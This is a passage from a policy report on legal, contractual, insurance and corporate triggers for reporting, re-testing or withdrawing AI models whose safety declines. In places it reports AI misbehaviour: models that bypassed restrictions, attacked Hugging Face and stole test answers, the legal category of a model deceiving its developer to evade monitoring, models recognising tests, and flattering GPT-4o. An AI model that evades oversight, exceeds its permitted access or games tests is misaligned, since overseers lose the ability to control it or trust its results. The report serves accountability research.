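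Paying customers therefore need the contract itself to permit testing. They could copy the GSA clause, which lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as configured for its users and requires suppliers to make best efforts to provide the tools. Zava recommends that private buyers try out this right during a pilot, since a test on a separate demonstration model wouldn't show how the real service behaves. The contract should also let the customer share its results with a regulator. Otherwise, several customers could find the same decline and none would be allowed to warn the others.

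### Insurance against falling performance

A customer or supplier can also insure against a decline. In February 2026, the insurer Mosaic and the reinsurer Munich Re launched cover of up to €15 million for losses from defined failures in an AI model's performance, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses*. The cover has automatic triggers based on a measured result. It pays when a system misses an accuracy target that the provider and its customer agreed beforehand, according to another Royal Gazette report.

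Insurance can cover a change in users as well as a fault in the model. For a model that helps credit unions decide on loans, Munich Re covers losses from data drift (a change in the model's inputs) and from shifts in borrowers' behaviour. Suppose a recession makes people with good records more likely to miss payments, and the model's accuracy falls from 95 to 90 per cent. The lender loses money although nobody changed the model. An insurance policy can compensate the lender without proof of who was at fault, but a clause that requires a fault in the system would not.

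The causes still matter to the insurer because they affect how often it will have to pay. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the premium depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is. Before offering cover, the company examines risks such as unrepresentative training data and data drift, and how the provider updates and monitors the model. A provider with good records of past changes may therefore pay a lower premium.

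This kind of insurance is best suited to frequent errors that each cost little, as Munich Re itself points out. A lender eventually learns which borrowers failed to repay, so it can calculate the model's accuracy from thousands of known outcomes. A hospital whose chatbot gives one dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations has far fewer cases and may never learn of some of them. Even if such answers became ten times as common, the chatbot could still meet an accuracy target of 99 per cent. A payout also does not restore the old version or stop the chatbot from answering patients, so the hospital would still need the right to roll back the model or suspend it.

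## Triggers in law and in company safety policies

Contracts protect only customers who can negotiate them, and most people who use a chatbot simply accept its terms. For them, any duty to report a decline in safety, re-test the system or withdraw it has to come from the law or the provider's own policy. These duties can also depend on a harmful event, a change to the system or a measured rate, but none of the AI laws and company policies described here sets a misbehaviour rate at which a provider must act.

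### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on the systems' performance for as long as the systems are in use. A provider that has reason to think a system no longer meets the Act's requirements must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The Act doesn't specify what failure rate would trigger this duty.

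The European Union AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider to report a serious incident, such as a death, as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider must report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, and sooner in the gravest cases. This requirement applies even if the system is no more dangerous than it was at release.

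A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters its purpose.

Most of these duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A hiring system sold before December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

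That exemption depends only on changes to the system, not on changes in how it is used. Suppose a company sells a hiring tool in 2027 and never alters it. If employers later use it on a group of applicants for whom it is less accurate, its error rate could double and the tool would still be exempt. The exemption also gives the company a reason not to make large improvements.

It is less clear whether the duty to report incidents applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and the reporting duty is in a later chapter. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists monitoring and incident reporting as applying since 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in regulated products. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed sections, so a provider could argue that the reporting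 duty doesn't yet apply to any system.

The rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the deadlines for reporting incidents:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
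- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused a death is enough to require the provider to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, adds a broader trigger. Signatories must update their risk report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case that it is safe no longer holds. Serious incidents, near misses and material changes in how people use the model can all count as grounds. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the company must act, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. Evidence from live use could therefore force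 a restriction, but each company defines acceptable risk for itself. The code concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, so a rise in bad advice to individual users might not count.

A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick, it applies to systems designed for this purpose and to those where such outputs are "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" because reasonable safeguards are missing. An investigator could test a system like Grok's image editor by repeating the same kinds of request. They would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate, but would not have to count victims or prove that the system had deteriorated.

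### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and their main trigger is a "critical safety incident". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists four kinds:

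- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone is killed or injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

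In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, according to National Law Review. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

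An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in summer 2026 was an early test of the California law. At a hearing in August, a state official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which left only the fourth kind of incident. The models had bypassed their restrictions and stolen test answers, but it was unclear whether this counted as deceiving OpenAI. The exception for tests arguably didn't apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk.

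Arnold and Llerena object that authorities often need a report to find out whether these conditions hold. The law requires a developer to report only if it already knows what the report should help to establish. After the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

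These laws would rarely cover an ordinary decline in safety. If an update tripled the number of unsafe answers a chatbot gave about self-harm and several users died, the deaths would fall far short of the catastrophic threshold, and the chatbot would not have escaped its developer's control. The EU rules for general-purpose models, however, could require a report if there were a reasonable suspicion that the model had caused even one of those deaths.

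Changing a model can also trigger duties under the state laws. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. In New York, a large developer's safety framework must explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial. A company could therefore decide that changes to system prompts never count, even though Grok's failure in July 2025 followed changes to its instructions.

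| Rule | Type of trigger | What the provider must do | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk system: serious incident | Event | Report it | 15 days or less | Start date open to dispute |
| EU, high-risk system: substantial modification | Change | Get a new assessment | Before the modified system goes on sale | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models: serious incident | Event | Report it | 2 to 15 days | In force |
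| EU code: safety case no longer holds | Event or change | Update the risk report, and restrict the model if necessary | Depends on the cause | Applies to signatories |
| California: critical safety incident | Event | Report it | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | In force |
| New York: critical safety incident | Event | Report it | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Starts 1 January 2027 |
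| California and New York: new or substantially modified model | Change | Publish a transparency report | By release | In force in California, starts 1 January 2027 in New York |

California's emergency office must publish its first annual summary of incidents by 1 January 2027. A low total would be hard to interpret because the threshold is so high. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

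### What the companies have promised

The leading companies' safety policies depend mostly on what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model with "high" ability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "critical" model needs them during development too. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its unreleased Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security (Fortune, 2026).

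That restriction came before release. The framework doesn't set a number of incidents or a rate of harmful answers in live use that would force OpenAI to withdraw a model. If attackers defeated the safeguards on a model with high biological ability, OpenAI would have strong grounds to reconsider whether those safeguards were adequate, but it would judge the evidence itself. Harmful flattery isn't one of the tracked abilities, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o voluntarily in 2025. Constantin reports that the company was rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

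The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also based on dangerous abilities. It covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The company can revise its safety case for a model after release, but the framework doesn't specify how much evidence from real-world use would require it to.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In earlier versions, the company promised to hold back if its safeguards fell short of the required standard. The new version relies more on public safety goals and regular risk reports. Those reports can draw on evidence from deployment, such as a successful jailbreak, but the policy doesn't specify a rate or number of events that would automatically lead to restrictions on a model.

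This discretion lets a company respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when it wrote the policy, and act on evidence too weak for a formal rule. But it also means that the people who weigh the evidence bear the commercial cost of acting on it. The GPT-4o case showed this risk, because staff released the update despite testers' doubts.

State law gives company policies some legal force. California already requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York will too. If a framework required the company to investigate whenever a standardised rate rose by half, a state could punish the company for not investigating. A promise to review safeguards "as appropriate" would be much harder to enforce.

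### How older laws handle deterioration

Medical device makers update AI software too, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them agree some changes in advance. With its application, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

1. A description of the changes that the manufacturer expects to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that each new version must achieve.
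3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer retrain software that looks for tumours on X-rays, provided the new version finds at least 92 per cent of tumours in a fixed set of images and wrongly flags no more than 8 per cent of healthy patients. The manufacturer can release a version that meets both limits without filing a new application. The plan doesn't cover a version that finds only 90 per cent of tumours, even if it is faster or cheaper.

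The manufacturer chooses the numbers, but it needs the FDA's agreement and must choose them before seeing the results. Such a plan would be harder to write for a chatbot, because no fixed test set represents everything people ask it. It could still work for particular risks. For example, a provider could promise not to release a new system prompt unless replayed conversations about self-harm met a limit set in advance.

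Pre-agreed plans can't prevent unplanned faults, such as the bug that erased Claude's reasoning, so device makers must also report problems with devices already in use. In the United States, they usually have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They have five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent a substantial risk to public health, which they can learn from an analysis of trends.

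EU medical device law comes closest to a trigger based on incident rates. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks. The law doesn't set a single threshold for all devices, and each manufacturer specifies in advance how it will detect such an increase.

Vehicle law puts less weight on whether a product has changed. *United States v. General Motors* (1975) concerned pickup trucks whose wheels had broken, often under heavy camper bodies. General Motors blamed owners for overloading the trucks. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a vehicle part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures" in normal operation. That number includes failures from misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but not failures from ordinary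 ageing and wear.

The number of failures has to be more than trivial, but the court did not set a figure. Whether the number is significant depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety. The government doesn't need to find the engineering fault. Once the government has shown enough failures, the manufacturer can defend itself by proving that unforeseeable misuse caused them.

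Applying this standard to a chatbot would avoid much of the argument over whether the users or the system had changed. A chatbot that often gave teenagers dangerous answers could be defective if the provider could foresee that teenagers would use it, even if it had given such answers since its release. The provider would have a better defence if the answers had gone to a few people who used an unusual jailbreak. But an engineer can't use the standard to decide whether to restore the previous version, because a product can be defective without having deteriorated.

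Carmakers also send the US vehicle safety regulator regular data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, together with production figures, so the regulator can calculate rates as well as totals. It can open a preliminary evaluation based on complaints and then move on to an engineering analysis, but it can order a recall only after formally deciding that the vehicle has a safety defect. Manufacturers often act before that decision. In October 2025, the regulator began investigating Waymo's driverless taxis after one passed a stopped school bus, and in December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles.

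### Two proposals and one update

Two proposals would make it clearer which AI updates need scrutiny. One is Abraham and Bucknall's three-part trigger, introduced in the previous section. A provider would disclose changes to components, including the system prompt, reasoning budget, filters, routing and tools. It would update its documentation when the model's answers drift, and fully re-evaluate the model after a large shift in abilities or refusals, or when the model gains a new dangerous ability.

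The drift and component triggers address a gap in current rules. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models set a numerical threshold for substantial modifications, but it measures the computing power used to modify the model. Abraham and Bucknall point out that it applies mainly to fine-tuning. The threshold doesn't cover a new line in a system prompt, because adding one requires no training.

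The other proposal sorts updates by purpose. The Future Society, a think tank, made it in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a post on the OECD's website that does not necessarily represent the OECD's views. Updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would need a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools could have a simpler assessment or none. The Future Society also argues that the rules should encourage safety improvements.

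Suppose a provider makes a chatbot's system prompt warmer and halves its reasoning budget to save money, without changing its weights. Its capability test scores stay the same. The share of 500 dangerous requests that it refuses falls from 97 to 95 per cent, which could easily be chance. Over the following month, unsafe answers double from 50 to 100 per 100,000 conversations that mention self-harm. A replay later confirms that the update caused the rise.

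| | Three-part trigger | OECD-hosted proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer system prompt | Disclose the change | Probably a simple assessment or none |
| Smaller reasoning budget | Disclose the change | Probably a simple assessment or none |
| Different wording in many answers | Update the documentation if the shift exceeds the limit | No separate duty |
| Slightly fewer refusals in tests | No full re-evaluation unless the limit is very low | No separate duty |
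| Twice as many unsafe answers in live use | No separate duty | No separate duty |

Neither proposal would require a full safety evaluation of this update, even though the update made the chatbot twice as dangerous for people discussing self-harm. The three-part trigger would at least create a public, dated record, which a regulator could use to match later complaints to the update. The Future Society also recommends monitoring how updates affect behaviour over time, but its post doesn't require companies to act if the results are bad.

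The OECD-hosted proposal would instead be the stricter one if the provider put the same chatbot into a new phone app. It would call for a comprehensive assessment, while the three-part trigger might require nothing because neither the components nor the answers to test prompts had changed. Yet a new app can bring in younger or more vulnerable users.

The best solution would combine the public log with The Future Society's attention to new platforms and add a trigger based on live use. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting the doubling in the example would take about 47,000 conversations about self-harm before the update and as many after it. A large provider could collect that many quickly, but a small one might need years and would have to rely more on tests and reports of individual cases.

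Doing a full assessment of every update that looks riskier would take a lot of work. The Future Society analysed 143 updates from five companies between October 2023 and January 2025 and found that 61.1 per cent could potentially increase systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm). That is about 87 updates, or an average of roughly one a month per company. The analysis sorted updates by their features and did not measure whether harm rose. A short check could come first, with a full assessment only if it found a problem.

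### How much evidence each duty should require

A needless investigation does much less harm than a needless withdrawal, so investigating should require less evidence. Suppose that missing a real decline in safety would do 100 units of harm, a needless investigation 1 unit, and a needless withdrawal 100. Under the earlier formula for choosing an alarm level, an investigation is worthwhile once the chance of a decline exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent, if the investigation would find and fix the fault. Withdrawal is worthwhile only once the chance exceeds 50 per cent.

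The state laws set a high threshold for reporting a critical incident, even though a report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reasons why the incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena argue that such a light duty should cover many more events, including unexpected behaviour that reveals a failure of security. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. This concern is fair, because a small office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the serious ones. Companies could report less urgent cases together every few months, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, and use the fast deadlines for continuing danger.

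Withdrawal should require stronger evidence because people come to depend on these systems, and an older version may lack recent security fixes. Before shutting down a chatbot, a regulator could require the provider to restore the old system prompt or turn off one feature while the investigation continues. When a possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible, waiting until it is more likely than not would be reckless, and the same formula supports acting at a much lower probability.

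The burden of proof can also shift during a case. A family whose child has been harmed can't replay thousands of private conversations to find out whether an update caused the harm, while the provider has the logs, the old versions and the dates of every change. It would be fairer to follow the vehicle case and require the provider to show why it isn't responsible once the regulator has shown a significant number of failures in foreseeable use.

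A provider that bears the burden of proof may be unable to show that its model has not become less safe, because it deleted conversations to protect privacy or because the harm involves a use that no earlier version faced. An organised campaign of complaints could also force it to defend a system that was working properly. Regulators should therefore require independent reports or a random sample before shifting the burden. Providers should have to keep old versions and graded results for a fixed period, but not every private conversation. If a provider destroys evidence that the law required it to keep, the regulator could reasonably assume that the evidence would have counted against the provider.

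### Gaming the tests and avoiding the search

Abraham and Bucknall suggest giving qualified outsiders access to secret questions and rotating the known ones, to make it harder for companies to tune their models to the questions used for a trigger.

The car industry shows why regulators also need evidence from ordinary use. In 2015, US authorities announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during normal driving, and the EU later added road tests to its approval process. An AI model can recognise a test without being programmed to, so a regulator should compare its test results with a sample of graded live conversations.

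When a trigger depends on evidence from live use, companies are also tempted not to look for it. Suppose two companies' chatbots each give 1,000 dangerous answers a month to the same number of users. One company searches carefully and finds 400, while the other finds 20. A law that required action after 100 known cases would require it only from the careful company, and newspapers would probably describe that company's chatbot as 20 times worse.

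New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to believe that one has. If a company never searches its logs, the period may never begin. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a company has a reason to do a poor risk assessment, or none, if the law requires it to report the findings but sets no minimum standard for the assessment.

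The law can reduce this temptation by making the search compulsory. It could require every large provider to grade a random sample of a set size and have outsiders check some of the grades. Regulators would then compare rates from similar searches instead of raw totals. Arnold and Llerena also propose letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that finding a problem doesn't automatically bring punishment. That protection shouldn't extend to a company that finds a serious danger and leaves it in place.

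The safe harbour that Abraham and Bucknall propose should also protect outsiders who test a service on behalf of a paying customer.

### The case against numerical thresholds

There are good reasons not to write a limit such as "no more than 10 unsafe answers per 100,000" into law yet, even though it would be easy to enforce. Rao and colleagues found that validated methods for monitoring deployed AI were still at an early stage. Two companies with different graders could report different rates for the same answers, and a company could lower its rate by choosing a more lenient grader. A chatbot for people in crisis will also have more dangerous conversations than a programming assistant, even if it handles each one better.

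A single limit could do harm in other ways. A company well below the limit could let its system deteriorate for months without breaking the law. A company could also meet the limit by making its system refuse to discuss suicide at all, leaving people without help. For extremely rare disasters, such as help with a biological weapon, a law triggered by a rising rate would take effect far too late.

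Legislators also have to act before they know which numerical thresholds will make sense. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because rules made too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave society exposed. It argues that disclosure laws can ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules.

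Words such as "material" and "substantial" leave companies largely free to decide, after seeing the results, that nothing important has happened. The device rules offer a better approach. Each AI provider could set its own limits before releasing an update, publish them with the name and version of its grader, and publicly explain any breach. The limits could differ for a medical chatbot and a programming tool. Companies would have an incentive to set loose limits, so the regulator would need the power to reject them and enough live data from other providers to recognise when a limit was too loose.
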